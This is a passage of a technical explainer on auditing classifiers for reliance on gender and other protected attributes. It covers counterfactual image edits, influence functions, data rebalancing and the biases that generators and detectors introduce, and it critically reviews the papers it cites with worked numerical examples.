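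The method can go wrong when the attribute and the label are correlated in the texts used for fitting. At 90% agreement, the average man also smiles more than the average woman, so the direction for gender includes part of the smile. The same calculation moves the unsmiling woman to about (0.62, 1.03), which represents a smiling man. Even a classifier that used only the mouth would change its prediction. This is the same entanglement that occurs in image generators, and balancing the texts before fitting avoids it here.

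Lemberger and Saillenfest tested the method on 40,000 short template texts about people in different moods. Swapping the names and pronouns in a text produces its counterfactual. In one version of the data, mood and gender were unrelated. In another, they planted a correlation by making 80% of the joyful people women, compared with 20% of the others. The effect is the average shift in the predicted probabilities, which ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change).

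| Classifier's training data | Effect of swapping the words | Effect of editing the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Mood and gender unrelated | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Planted correlation | 0.225 | 0.280 |

The word swap shifted the predictions considerably even for the classifier that was not expected to use gender. Replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" probably changes much in BERT's list besides gender, and the measure includes shifts in any direction. Editing the representation separated the two classifiers much more clearly, though it gave a larger effect than the word swap when the correlation was planted. If the texts used for fitting contained the same correlation, the smile example suggests one possible reason for this larger effect.

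On the biographies, the method found eight of the ten pairs of occupations that De-Arteaga and colleagues had listed, but with much larger effects. Among men's biographies correctly labelled "interior designer" after the edit, 38% had been labelled "architect" before it, compared with 4.7% for the word swap. The classifiers differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Occupation and gender are also correlated in these biographies, so an edit towards "woman" may also be an edit towards interior design. Edits to single words show that moving along a gender direction can change other parts of a word's meaning. The nearest word to the edited "bridesmaids" was "groomsmen", as one would hope, but "dress" became "jersey" and "feminist" became "marxist".

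Lemberger and Saillenfest then added the edited biographies to the training data with their original occupations. The average effect of editing gender fell from 0.088 to 0.003, and accuracy stayed at about 79%. The average gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men's and women's occupations shrank much less, from 0.070 to 0.060. Erasure gave almost the same gap, 0.059. Both methods target only the direction that separates men's and women's biographies overall, so a classifier can still use differences outside that direction, such as those between male and female surgeons.

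## Changing the training data to test the cause

If a classifier starts to predict a smile when a woman's face in a photograph is changed to a man's, it relies on gender, but the change does not show where that reliance came from. The training photographs may have included few smiling women, or the labellers may have overlooked women's smiles, and either can produce the same classifier.

The two-feature rule gives the mouth a weight of 1 and the group feature a weight of 1.31. It was learned from correctly labelled data in which smile and group agreed in 90% of cases. Suppose instead that men and women smile equally often, but the labellers mark 45% of the smiling women as not smiling and 45% of the unsmiling men as smiling. The best linear rule has the same weights, so every counterfactual input gives the same result.

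Changing the training data distinguishes the two cases. In the first, training on equal numbers of faces from every combination of label and group reduces the weight of the group feature to 0. In the second, the same change leaves the weight at 0.25 because many labels are still wrong. It reaches 0 only when those labels are corrected.

The simplest way to test whether a correlation in the training data causes the reliance is to alter that correlation, retrain the classifier and generate the counterfactual explanations again. If the classifier then relies less on the protected attribute, the correlation probably contributed to the reliance.

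### Removing blonde women

The removal of blonde women from CelebA, mentioned earlier, was a test of this kind. In *Plausible Counterfactuals*, Alejandro Barredo-Arrieta and Javier Del Ser used it on a network that tells men from women. Their generator redraws a face according to thirteen attributes, such as hair colour, bangs, eyeglasses and age. A search program, which needs only the classifier's output, then finds pictures that balance realism, misleading the classifier and similarity to the original in different ways.

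With the full training set, the pictures that changed the classifier's prediction to "female" repeatedly showed men with blond hair, and those that changed it to "male" showed women with darker hair. After the researchers removed the blonde women and retrained the classifier, the probability of "male" in the new series for one man fell sharply even in pictures where his hair was not blond. In the series for one woman, other attributes changed, such as her bangs and apparent age. Hair colour still seemed to affect her result, but less than before.

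This fits the idea that the classifier had learned to use hair colour from the many blonde women in CelebA. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper shows the new results for only one man and one woman and gives no counts. Removing all blonde women also reverses the correlation between hair colour and gender instead of eliminating it, since every blond person left in the training set is a man. This may be why hair colour still mattered.

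A cleaner test would keep enough blonde women to make blond hair equally common in both groups. It would also compare the resulting classifier with one trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen women. Otherwise a change might be due to having fewer women in the training data.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser already suspected hair colour. An auditor without a suspected cause would have to retrain the classifier for every set of training examples that might matter. Influence functions instead use the trained model to estimate the effect of retraining.

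A model can learn the average of 100 numbers by minimising the total squared error. Suppose the average is 10 and one of the numbers is 30. At the minimum, the slopes of the 100 separate errors add up to zero. After the 30 is removed, the remaining slopes don't add up to zero, so the learned average has to change until they do. Dividing the slope of the removed error by the curvature of the total error estimates this change. The estimate is a fall of 0.2, and the actual fall is 0.202.

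The estimate gets worse for large groups. If 20 of the 100 numbers are 30 and the average is still 10, adding up the separate effects of removing each 30 gives an estimated fall of 4 in the average. But the other 80 numbers average 5, so the actual fall is 5.

### Concept Influence for Fairness

Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, use influence functions to estimate how a model's unfairness would change if a training example had come from another group, had another label or had other features. Earlier work had considered only removing examples or giving them different weights. In their framework, Concept Influence for Fairness (CIF), an altered example ẑ replaces the original z, and the influence of the swap is approximately

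−∇ℓ_fair(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (∇ℓ(z; θ̂) − ∇ℓ(ẑ; θ̂))

- θ̂ stands for the trained model's parameters.
- ℓ is the training loss on one example, and ∇ℓ is its slope with respect to the parameters. The bracket is the difference between the slopes for the old and the new example.
- H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. Multiplying the bracket by its inverse gives the direction and relative size of the shift in the parameters.
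- ℓ_fair measures the model's unfairness on separate validation data. Its slope converts the shift in the parameters into a change in unfairness.

A positive influence means the swap should make the model fairer. The formula leaves out a factor of 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

Yao and Liu use three measures of unfairness. Demographic parity compares the share of positive predictions in the two groups. Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison only among people whose correct label is positive. Equality of odds averages the gap between the groups among people with positive labels and the gap among people with negative labels. Because shares of yes-or-no answers don't change smoothly with the parameters, they use average scores instead.

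All three are gaps between groups, not measures of reliance, so an auditor would have to repeat the attribute counterfactuals on the retrained model to measure reliance.

Yao and Liu call the change to an example an override:

| Override | Features | Label | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Unchanged | Set to the other value | Unchanged |
| Group | Mapped to the other group | Predicted by the trained model | Set to the other group |
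| Feature | Mapped to people with the other value of the chosen feature | Predicted by the trained model | Unchanged |

For a group override, Yao and Liu train a GAN to map all of a person's features to the other group, using the optimal-transport approach of *FlipTest*. For a feature override, such as changing "Young" in CelebA, they learn a similar mapping between people with and without the feature. CIF can also handle removal by leaving out ẑ.

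On CelebA, the GAN's faces were too close to the originals to affect fairness much, so the researchers replaced each generated face with the most similar real face from the target group, as measured by the classifier's internal features. An override on CelebA removes one photograph and adds a copy of another.

### Four datasets and a retraining check

Yao and Liu tested CIF on four datasets:

- a synthetic set of 1,000 examples
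- COMPAS, which contains criminal records for predicting reoffending, with race as the protected attribute and age above 45 as the feature to override
- the US census income data, with sex as the protected attribute and race as the feature
- CelebA, with "Attractive" as the label, gender as the protected attribute and "Young" as the feature

The CelebA model was a neural network, and the others were logistic regressions. On each dataset, the researchers replaced the most influential examples and retrained the model ten times. They report clear improvements on all three measures. On COMPAS, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was about as good as that of an established method that adds a fairness constraint during training.

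Label overrides worked well on the real data but not on the synthetic data, whose labels were correct. When the researchers added wrong labels to the synthetic data, overriding the top 10% of examples left a demographic parity gap of at most 6.5%, compared with 12.4% when the labels were correct. They conclude that wrong labels can be a significant source of unfairness.

However, a label can be correct even if changing it has a high influence. Every label in the two-feature example is correct. Suppose unfairness is the gap between men's and women's average scores in a validation set where both smile equally often. Relabelling a typical smiling man as "not smiling" then has a positive influence, because it adds an error that offsets the correlation and narrows the gap.

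Tests that deliberately add faults to the training data give better evidence that CIF can find a cause. In the census data, Yao and Liu flipped between 15% and 55% of the labels, depending on sex and income, which raised the demographic parity gap from 16.1% to 49.6%. CIF identified the flipped labels more precisely than random selection did. In another test, they added many extra examples of high-earning men, which raised the gap to 42.6%. Almost all the examples with the highest influence for a group override were men.

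The researchers also compared the estimates with the results of retraining. On COMPAS, they removed the 100 examples with the highest influence, retrained the model and measured the change in demographic parity. They repeated this with the next 100 examples, and so on. When plotted against each other, the estimated and actual changes lay roughly on a straight line.

This check tests only removal, and only on a logistic regression, a simple model for which influence functions work comparatively well. It doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for the three overrides or for the CelebA network. The fairness improvements show that replacing the top-ranked examples helped, but they don't show that the estimate for each example was right.

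### Labels from the model under study

When CIF overrides the group, the trained model supplies the new label, so any bias in the model can enter the altered example. Suppose an override turns a typical smiling man at (1, 1) into a smiling woman at (1, −1). With her correct label, "smiling", the swap has an influence of +3.6 and should narrow the gap in average scores. But the trained two-feature rule gives her a score of 1 − 1.31 = −0.31 and labels her "not smiling". With that label, the influence is −2.4, so the swap should widen the gap.

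A mapping learned from the training data may not preserve the smile. In these data, 90% of the men and 10% of the women smile, so a mapping that reproduces the women's features has to turn most smiling men into unsmiling women. The rule labels such a woman correctly, but swapping a typical smiling man for a typical unsmiling woman has an influence of 0, because both fit the correlation equally well. An auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that the mix of people in the training data does not contribute to the gap.

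CIF replaces only the examples with the highest estimated influence, so it should avoid most harmful replacements. Yao and Liu found that group overrides helped in most cases, especially with demographic parity. Still, an auditor should have people label a sample of the altered examples. Labeling smiles is easy, but labeling loan decisions is much harder because nobody knows what the lender would have decided about the altered applicant.

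Despite their paper's title, Yao and Liu say that their work does not belong to causal inference, and they use "counterfactual" in its everyday sense. Retraining still supports the narrow causal claim that replacing one set of examples with another changed the model's unfairness.

### Removing a group or flipping a few labels

CIF ranks single examples, which can leave an auditor with a long list and no obvious pattern. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, describe whole groups instead. Their software, Gopher, looks for patterns such as "female and aged 45 or over" and estimates how much of the bias would disappear if everyone who fits the pattern were missing. The responsibility of a group S is

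R(S) = (F(θ) − F(θ₋S)) / F(θ)

F(θ) is the bias of the original model, and F(θ₋S) is the bias of a model trained without S, a group of training examples. A responsibility of 0.5 means that removing the group halves the bias. Gopher divides responsibility by the group's share of the training data, so that small groups with large effects rank highest. Without this division, the best explanation could be the whole dataset, since a model trained on nothing would guess at random and treat everyone alike.

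On a German credit dataset, older people are more likely to count as good risks. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training data, and retraining without them reduced the bias by 55%. But this doesn't show that their labels were wrong. If older women really did repay more reliably, removing them keeps the model from learning a true difference.

Gopher can also search for a change to the group's records that would reduce the bias. Changing the same women's records to those of men under 45 reduced the bias by 42%. Like CIF's overrides, such a change can suggest which part of the records matters, while removing the records takes away everything about the group at once.

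An estimate can miss the main cause of bias, as happened with the census data. Pradhan and colleagues explain that these data report household income for married people, and most of the married people are men, so men look like higher earners. Removing everyone who is married, about 47% of the data, eliminated almost all the bias. Yet being married was not among the top three patterns Gopher reported for a neural network.

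The researchers attribute this to a low score. But the score is about 2 (a reduction of nearly 100% divided by 47%), and none of the three listed patterns scores above 1.8 when the scores are calculated from retraining results. A more likely reason is that Gopher ranks patterns by their estimated effects, and the estimates were far too small for this network.

A person may want to know whether biased labels affected a decision about them. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) flip a few training labels, retrain the network and check whether its prediction for that person changes. They can't try every combination, because there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 10,000.

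Their program therefore ranks the training examples in two ways. The first uses linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the labels with the largest weights matter most. The second is based on how similarly the network's neurons respond to the person and to each training example. The program then combines the rankings and flips one more label at a time until the prediction changes or it reaches a limit.

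Kim and colleagues tested this method on more than 1,100 cases from seven datasets and found it more effective than influence functions, which were also slow. A changed prediction shows that the decision depended on the flipped labels, but not that those labels were biased. The auditor still has to examine the people whose labels the program flipped.

### Adding balanced examples

Removing data to break a correlation can leave too few examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues add generated faces in pairs, with the same label but opposite genders. They start from a random latent code z and compute a second code:

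z′ = z − 2 · (w_gᵀz + b_g) / (1 − (w_gᵀw_t)²) · (w_g − (w_gᵀw_t)w_t)

Here w_g is the latent direction for gender, w_t is the direction for the label, and both have length 1. The number b_g sets the boundary between the genders. The last bracket removes from the gender direction any part that would also change the label. The fraction sets the distance moved so that the gender score changes sign but keeps its size.

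The researchers added 160,000 such pairs to CelebA's 162,770 training photographs. For attributes with fairly reliable labels, the average gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points, each uncertain by about 5 points. Switching the gender of a generated face changed the classifier's score by 0.06 on average, down from 0.09. This suggests that the correlation contributed to the classifier's reliance on gender, although the same generator produced both the training pairs and the test faces.

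As a control, the researchers added only the first face of each pair. The classifier then did worse on the fairness measures than one trained on the real photographs alone, so the improvement came from the balance between the genders and not from having more pictures.

The classifier should still rely on the group feature to some extent, because the real photographs keep their original correlation. In the two-feature example, adding balanced pairs in the same proportion would reduce the agreement between smile and group from 90% to about 63%, and the weight of the group feature from 1.31 to 0.23. The method worked less well when an attribute was very unevenly distributed between men and women. In those cases, adding pairs left a gap of 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for training separate classifiers for the two genders and combining them.

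Ramaswamy and colleagues also use a previously trained classifier to label these faces, but they give both faces in a pair the label it predicts for the first. A wrong label therefore applies equally to a man and a woman and can't recreate the correlation. Discarding pairs whose two faces received different predictions made the fairness results slightly worse, perhaps because those are the faces for which the classifier's predictions depend most on gender.

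In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) generate label counterfactuals, which are pictures edited to change a classifier's prediction, and ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, for the correct label of each. If the classifier predicts "smiling" for an edited picture but the teacher sees no smile, the classifier has relied on a shortcut. Adding the picture to the training data with the teacher's label corrects this reliance.

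With 100 smiling faces and 1,000 unsmiling ones, this raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 77.6% to 89.6%. But the teacher in the experiments was another classifier trained on better data, so some of the gain may come from what the teacher had learned from the additional data.

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, instead label each altered picture with the class that the first classifier assigns to it. If a small change to a picture of a waterbird makes that classifier call it a land bird, they train a new classifier on the altered picture with the label "land bird". The new classifier was trained only on such pictures but still learned to label the original ones correctly. On bird pictures in which bird type correlates with background, its accuracy on the worst-performing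 combination of bird type and background was 76%, compared with 65% for ordinary training.

The researchers chose the new labels at random, so the original backgrounds no longer predicted them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because changes that weren't designed to look plausible reached only 57% to 63% with the same kind of labels. The title overstates the result, since overall accuracy was 87% and a gap of about 10 points remained. The paper reports an advantage over ordinary training for the birds but not for a second dataset of dogs, and it doesn't test protected attributes.

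### Influence estimates in deep networks

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. *IMU* (2025) summarises a study by Basu and colleagues, who found that influence estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining and depended on the network's depth, width and regularisation. It also notes that later work has defended using influence functions in deep networks.

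*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies two main sources of error. Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and the formula describes a model that continues training from its final parameters, whereas real retraining starts from scratch. For a big network, H is also too large to invert directly, so researchers have to approximate its inverse, which adds further error. Yao and Liu do this by repeating a simple update on random batches of data, but according to *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025), this method tends to give inaccurate estimates.

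The result of retraining also depends on the network's random starting weights and the order of its training examples. In an experiment with a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that this random variation almost completely hid the effect of removing one example. The predicted effects matched the real ones only after averaging over many training runs. Some apparent failures of influence functions may therefore be due to noise in the retraining used to check them.

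Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the most influential training examples have the property responsible for a model's prediction. They trained small language models with and without sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They then took cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, since the sentences were the likely reason, and counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained that construction or fact.

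With the best method, this share was up to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time. For facts, the share was at most 35%. For example, when a model trained on Wikipedia had learned that Paris is the capital of France, the influential sentences often mentioned only Paris or only France.

Many of the other sentences were still indirectly relevant, and the models did not classify people. But the results suggest that in a fairness audit, the examples with the most influence on a gender gap may share something else with the affected people, such as their occupation or the style of their photographs. An auditor who inspects only those examples could then blame the wrong feature.

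*GUDA* (2026) treats a model retrained without a group of examples as the natural gold standard for measuring that group's effect. An auditor can use influence estimates to decide which groups to test, then retrain several times with and without each group. To attribute a difference between the two sets of models to the group, the auditor should check that it is larger than the variation between runs on the same data.

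## When the image generator or the attribute detector is the source of the bias

A smile classifier that responds only to the mouth can look biased if the generator changes the rest of the face whenever it changes the mouth, or if the attribute detector is more likely to label a smiling face as male. Either tool can also hide a real reliance on a protected attribute.

### A false alarm in the two-feature example

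Suppose the classifier in the two-feature example does not use the group feature, x2, and predicts "smiling" whenever the mouth feature, x1, is positive. But the generator was trained on data in which smile and group agree in 90% of cases. There, x1 has a variance of 2, half from the smile and half from noise, and its covariance with x2 is 0.8. A generator that moves the features together, as they vary in its training data, raises x2 by 0.8/2 = 0.4 for every increase of 1 in x1.

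If an auditor changes x1 from −1 to 2 for the typical unsmiling woman, her group feature goes from −1 to 0.2. The pictures show a woman turning into a man, although the classifier gives the group feature no weight.

At the decision boundary, where x1 = 0, her group feature is still −0.6, so the false alarm comes from extrapolating past the boundary. The same is true for most other women. Among those who start at x1 = −1, about 12% have a positive group feature at the boundary, and about 66% have one at x1 = 2.

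Stopping at the boundary would avoid most of these false alarms, but it would also miss weak reliance. The classifier trained at 70% agreement, which gave the group feature a weight of 0.37, also reached the boundary with that feature at about −0.6. The feature turned positive when x1 reached 1.7, compared with 1.5 here. The two series of pictures would therefore look almost the same, even though only the classifier trained at 70% agreement relies on gender.

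The mix-up depends on what the generator learned. Assume that the generator scales its latent coordinates so that its training data vary equally in every direction, and that the classifier gives the mouth a weight of 1 and the group feature a weight of w. A step along the gradient then changes the group feature by

(0.8 + 1.25w) / (2 + 0.8w)

for every 1 that the mouth feature changes, where 1.25 is the variance of x2. If the generator learned from data with 50% agreement, the covariance of 0.8 becomes 0 and the ratio is 1.25w/2. The table compares both with a generator that has a separate, unscaled coordinate for each feature, as in the earlier sections.

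| Weight of the group feature | Separate coordinates | Generator trained at 90% agreement | Generator trained at 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| −0.64 | −0.64 | 0 | −0.40 |

The last row shows the opposite error. This classifier favours women, and switching a face from woman to man lowers its score by 1.28. But the generator tends to make smiling faces more male, which exactly cancels this effect, so the pictures show only the mouth changing.

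### Comparing with an unbiased classifier

The most direct control is to run the same generator on a second classifier that does not use gender. If the second classifier's counterfactuals change gender equally often, the generator or the detector is the likely cause. In the table, the generator trained at 90% agreement gives 0.80 for the biased rule and 0.40 for the mouth-only rule, so we can still distinguish the two rules. But subtracting one value from the other does not recover the classifier's weight of 1.31.

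In the smile test described earlier, gender changed in 7% to 15% of the counterfactuals for the classifier trained on data without the planted correlation, depending on the method and the direction of the change. An auditor who found that gender changed in 10% of the counterfactuals for an unknown classifier would therefore have little reason to call it biased.

Rodríguez and colleagues note that Progressive Exaggeration trains its generator on the same data as the classifier, so the test changed both at once. The generator for the biased classifier had also seen only smiling men and unsmiling women, and it could have learned to link smiles to men independently of the classifier. DiVE's generator had not learned from those photographs, so its increases, from 10% to 22% for added smiles and from 7% to 36% for removed ones, are better evidence about the classifier.

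An unbiased comparison classifier requires a second training run and enough labelled photographs to balance the groups. An outside auditor who doesn't have the company's data or know how it trained its model can only approximate one. Balancing one attribute also leaves the others correlated, so the comparison classifier may learn its own shortcuts.

### Edits that change too much

Denton and colleagues balanced their examples by the "Male" label before finding a direction for makeup in their generator, but moving along that direction sometimes changed hair and beards too. Balancing the examples changes which direction the separator finds, but the generator has already learned from unbalanced photographs how faces vary.

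They warn against reading such side effects as causes. Makeup does not change a person's hair, but the latent space models only associations between makeup and hairstyles, not causation. A large score sensitivity may therefore mean that the classifier responds to the makeup or to something else that changed along with it.

To separate these, Denton and colleagues propose a measure of what people see:

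E[Perceive_a′(G(z), G(z + d))]

Here d is the direction for the attribute the auditor wants to change, such as makeup, and a′ is another attribute, such as hair length. Perceive is 1 if a person sees a difference in a′ between the two pictures and 0 if not. A clean makeup edit would score high for makeup and near 0 for every other attribute. The paper leaves the large-scale version of this test for later work.

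Checking with human raters requires a rating for every pair of pictures and every attribute, and it covers only the attributes on the questionnaire. People also overlook gradual changes, as most of the crowd workers did when pictures of smiling women slowly turned into pictures of men. Raters who see only the first and last pictures might notice these changes more often.

Newer generators have the same problem. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) edited celebrity portraits with a diffusion model and a causal graph. In the graph, smiling opens the mouth and has no effect on hair or eyeglasses. But in early experiments, changing the smile sometimes removed a person's hair or glasses, which the researchers attribute to spurious correlations. They reduced the problem by giving the model four more attributes as inputs ("Male", "Wearing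 Lipstick", "Bald" and "Wearing Hat") and holding them fixed during the edit.

This remedy requires labels for each attribute that might interfere, and someone has to notice the side effect first. It can also hide the bias the auditor is looking for, because a label counterfactual made with "Male" held fixed can't show whether the classifier would otherwise have led the edit to change the person's gender.

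Stronger edits also change more of the face. Diffusion models tend to ignore part of the user's request, and raising a setting called the guidance scale makes them follow it more closely. In one version of the model, the success of smile edits, measured with a classifier's F1 score, rose from 95.7% without guidance to 99.6% at the highest setting. A measure of how different the edited face looks from the unedited one rose from 0.10 to 0.16. The clearer smile accounts for part of that increase, but Rasal and colleagues also describe a general loss of the person's identity. Raising the guidance is similar to pushing x1 past the boundary.

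Researchers can measure exactly how much a biased generator distorts an audit when a program draws the images to specification. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) uses small pictures of objects that vary in shape, colour, size, drawing style and position. A deliberately faulty generator made objects 30% larger in the "rough" style and 21% smaller in the "sketchy" one, so changing the style also changed the size. For each factor, the audit calculates an F-statistic, which is high if the factor accounts for much of the variation in the results.

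| Factor | Perfect generator | Faulty generator |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| Shape | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Position | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Style | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Colour | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Size ranked first and style near the bottom with the perfect generator, but with the faulty one style ranked first and size third. The fault made style look much more important than it was and hid most of the effect of size. It also reduced the figure for shape by almost half, although it didn't involve shape. Comparing the two generators reveals the fault, but this requires a perfect generator, and nobody has one for faces.

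### Changes the generator cannot make

A label counterfactual can contain only features that the generator can draw. Cohen and colleagues list this as one limitation of their method, because a biased generator can restrict which features change and so prevent a spurious feature from being found.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two methods for adding beards to women's faces in CelebA, where bearded women are rare. The older method made the classifier detect a beard in 74.8% of cases, often by adding unnatural-looking facial hair. The new method did so in only 1.3% of cases, because it had learned which attributes occur together and avoids rare combinations.

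The paper presents this as a sign of realism, which it is for someone who wants believable pictures. But if a smile classifier gave lower scores to anyone with a beard, an auditor using the new method could almost never observe this effect on a woman's face. The older method would produce pictures of women with beards, but the classifier might react to the pasted-looking edges instead of the beard. Neither method would show whether the classifier treats a woman with facial hair differently.

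A finding of "no reliance" therefore needs a positive control. The auditor can build a classifier known to use the feature, as Cohen and colleagues did when they added part of an eyebrow score to a smile score, and check whether the method detects that reliance. If the method misses the planted reliance, it would probably miss real reliance too. The auditor has to repeat this for every feature of interest, so the control can't help with features nobody thought of.

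### Generators trained on other data

A generator trained on data without the correlation should not reproduce it. In the table, the generator trained at 50% agreement correctly leaves the group feature unchanged when the classifier does not use it. Denton and colleagues recommend training the generator on a larger and more diverse set of faces than is available for the classifier. Rodríguez and colleagues likewise expect a generator trained on biased data to produce biased counterfactuals.

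*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion 3, an existing general-purpose image generator, instead of training one for the task. It tests the method on CelebA with a planted correlation between hair colour and gender. Using an existing generator saves a training run, and the generator can't learn correlations from the auditor's photographs. But it has already learned correlations from its own training images, and an auditor who didn't choose those images may not know what those correlations are.

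A different correlation in the generator's training data can be as misleading as the original one. If smiling had been associated with women just as strongly in that data, the generator's counterfactuals would show no change of gender for a classifier with a weight of 0.64 on the group feature, which is a substantial bias in favour of men.

An auditor can learn more from two generators with opposite correlations than from either alone. For the mouth-only classifier, one generator would raise the group feature by 0.40 for every unit of change in the mouth, and the other would lower it by 0.40. For the rule with a weight of 1.31, both would raise it, by 0.80 and 0.88. If the direction of the change depends on the generator, the auditor should suspect the generator. Finding two suitable collections of photographs is hard, because correlations such as the one between makeup and gender probably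 have the same direction in most of them.

Broad training data can also make a generator worse at producing counterfactuals. In their bird experiments, Cohen and colleagues used an autoencoder trained on a varied collection of photographs, and it had difficulty changing the birds' features. They think this was probably because the training data was so broad, and that a generator better at representing birds would give clearer counterfactuals. An auditor who replaces a narrow generator with a broad one may therefore get fewer false alarms but miss more cases where the classifier relies on a protected attribute.

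### Detectors with shortcuts

The audit can go wrong even if the generator in the two-feature example is perfect. Suppose the generator changes only the mouth, and a separate detector predicts the person's gender from both features. If the detector was trained on the data with 90% agreement, the best linear rule gives the mouth 0.15 times the weight of the group feature, because men smile more often in those data.

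This detector is right about 98% of the time on data like its training data. But if the generator raises x1 from −1 to 2 and changes nothing else, the detector's output switches from "woman" to "man" for about 7% of the women who started at −1. These women's group feature was already close to zero. An auditor would record a change of gender in these cases, although the classifier does not use gender and the generator does not change it.

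The usual smile test uses a classifier trained on ordinary CelebA photographs as the detector, which assumes that those photographs are free of such correlations. Jeanneret and colleagues object that this assumption can be largely wrong, since many CelebA attributes are correlated to some degree. Their objection also applies to their own figures, because the detector they use to count changed attributes and calculate Correlation Difference is a face recognition network that they trained further on CelebA.

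Cohen and colleagues describe two classifiers that share a shortcut. A cow classifier and a chicken classifier both give a low score to any picture with a beach in it. When a counterfactual for the cow classifier replaces a farm with a beach, both scores fall, so relative change is positive and cows appear to be related to chickens. They do not regard this as a false result, because the two classifiers do use the same feature. The mistake is to assume that the second classifier measures the concept it is named after. Cohen and colleagues therefore refer to classifiers by their label names, such as "mouth_slightly_open", and not by the concept.

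The same could happen with faces if a smile classifier and a "Male" detector both responded to lipstick. Removing the lipstick would change both outputs. An auditor could correctly say that the smile classifier uses a proxy for gender, but would be wrong to say that it responds to the shape of a man's face. The difference affects the repair, because adding photographs of smiling women without lipstick would address a reliance on lipstick but might do little about a reliance on face shape.

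A faulty detector can also cause an audit to miss a real shortcut. In Cohen and colleagues' second case, the cow classifier relies only on whether there is a beach, and the beach detector relies only on whether there is a cow. The counterfactual changes the beach and leaves the cow alone. The detector's score stays the same, so the relative change is 0, and the auditor concludes that the cow classifier doesn't use beaches.

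### Several detectors and human judges

To catch such errors, Cohen and colleagues suggest training several detectors for the same attribute on different datasets, so that on average they respond to the attribute itself. They also suggest varying each detector's training data and having experts look at the counterfactuals. Using several detectors helps if they rely on different shortcuts. If every dataset links lipstick to women, all the detectors may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Each dataset also needs its own labels for the attribute.

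Rodríguez and colleagues chose a detector based on a face recognition network because it had been trained on a different task with about ten times as much data, which made it less likely to share the classifier's biases. They then compared the detector with the judgments of twenty people, who looked at counterfactuals that had changed the classifier's answer and said whether the main attribute, such as a smile, was present.

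The correlation between the participants' answers and the detector's ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the method used to generate the pictures. Rodríguez and colleagues stress that these correlations are statistically significant, but they are low, and the detector's answers would account for only 3% to 14% of the variation in the participants' answers. Counterfactuals are harder to judge than ordinary photographs, since many are borderline by design. But an audit depends on these pictures, and the gender version of the same detector had been perfectly accurate on real photographs.

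The gap between xGEM+ and DiVE was also smaller when people judged the counterfactuals. Based on the participants' answers, 38.4% of the counterfactuals from xGEM+ were non-trivial, meaning that they fooled the classifier without changing the main attribute, compared with 41.9% for the full version of DiVE. In the earlier test on the label "Young", the detector's figures were 18.6% and 51.1%. The tests used different images, and the human one covered many attributes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of DiVE's apparent advantage may depend on the detector.

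Human judges can't settle a person's gender or age either, because they can only report how the face looks to them. The CelebA labels also record only how faces looked to people, and human judges may associate smiles and makeup with gender in the same way.

### Counting only the successes

Researchers normally score only the counterfactuals that changed the classifier's prediction. Those that failed to change it explain little, but excluding them can distort a comparison between methods, because the successes may come from the faces whose predictions are easiest to change.

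For example, when Jeanneret and colleagues reran DiVE, allowing up to 100 optimisation steps raised its success rate on smiles from 44.6% to 92.0% but made the pictures worse.

| DiVE | Label | Same person, by face recognition | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Smile | 97.3% | 29.4 |
| Up to 100 steps | Smile | 73.4% | 36.8 |
| As published | Young | 98.2% | 33.8 |
| Up to 100 steps | Young | 52.2% | 39.9 |

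The published score of 97.3% described the faces that had already succeeded, which were the easy ones to change. If those faces stayed the same, the figures imply that the software recognised only about half of the newly successful smile faces as the same person.

Rodríguez and colleagues had limited the search to 20 steps because, they wrote, this was enough to find more than 90% of the counterfactuals. The rerun doesn't fit that statement. Even if they meant 90% of the counterfactuals that the method eventually finds, 44.6 is only 48% of 92.0. Different classifiers or settings may explain the gap.

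Selection can also make a classifier look fairer. Under the biased rule with a weight of 1.31 on the group feature, a smiling woman at (1, −1) is just on the wrong side of the boundary, and her nearest counterfactual has a group feature of about −0.85. The unsmiling woman at (−1, −1) is much further from the boundary, and her nearest counterfactual has a group feature of 0.11. A method that finds a counterfactual only for the first woman would show no change of gender, while one that finds both would show a change in one of the two cases.

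Auditors should report how often a method fails and for whom. To compare two methods, they can either give both enough steps to reach similar success rates or score only the faces on which both succeed. More steps take more computing time and can force unrealistic changes. Scoring only shared successes leaves out the difficult faces, where reliance on gender may be easiest to see. When comparing variants of DiME, Jeanneret and colleagues scored the same number of successful pictures from each and repeated the calculation ten times, because FID depends on sample size. This controls for the number of pictures, but the variants may still be scored on different faces.

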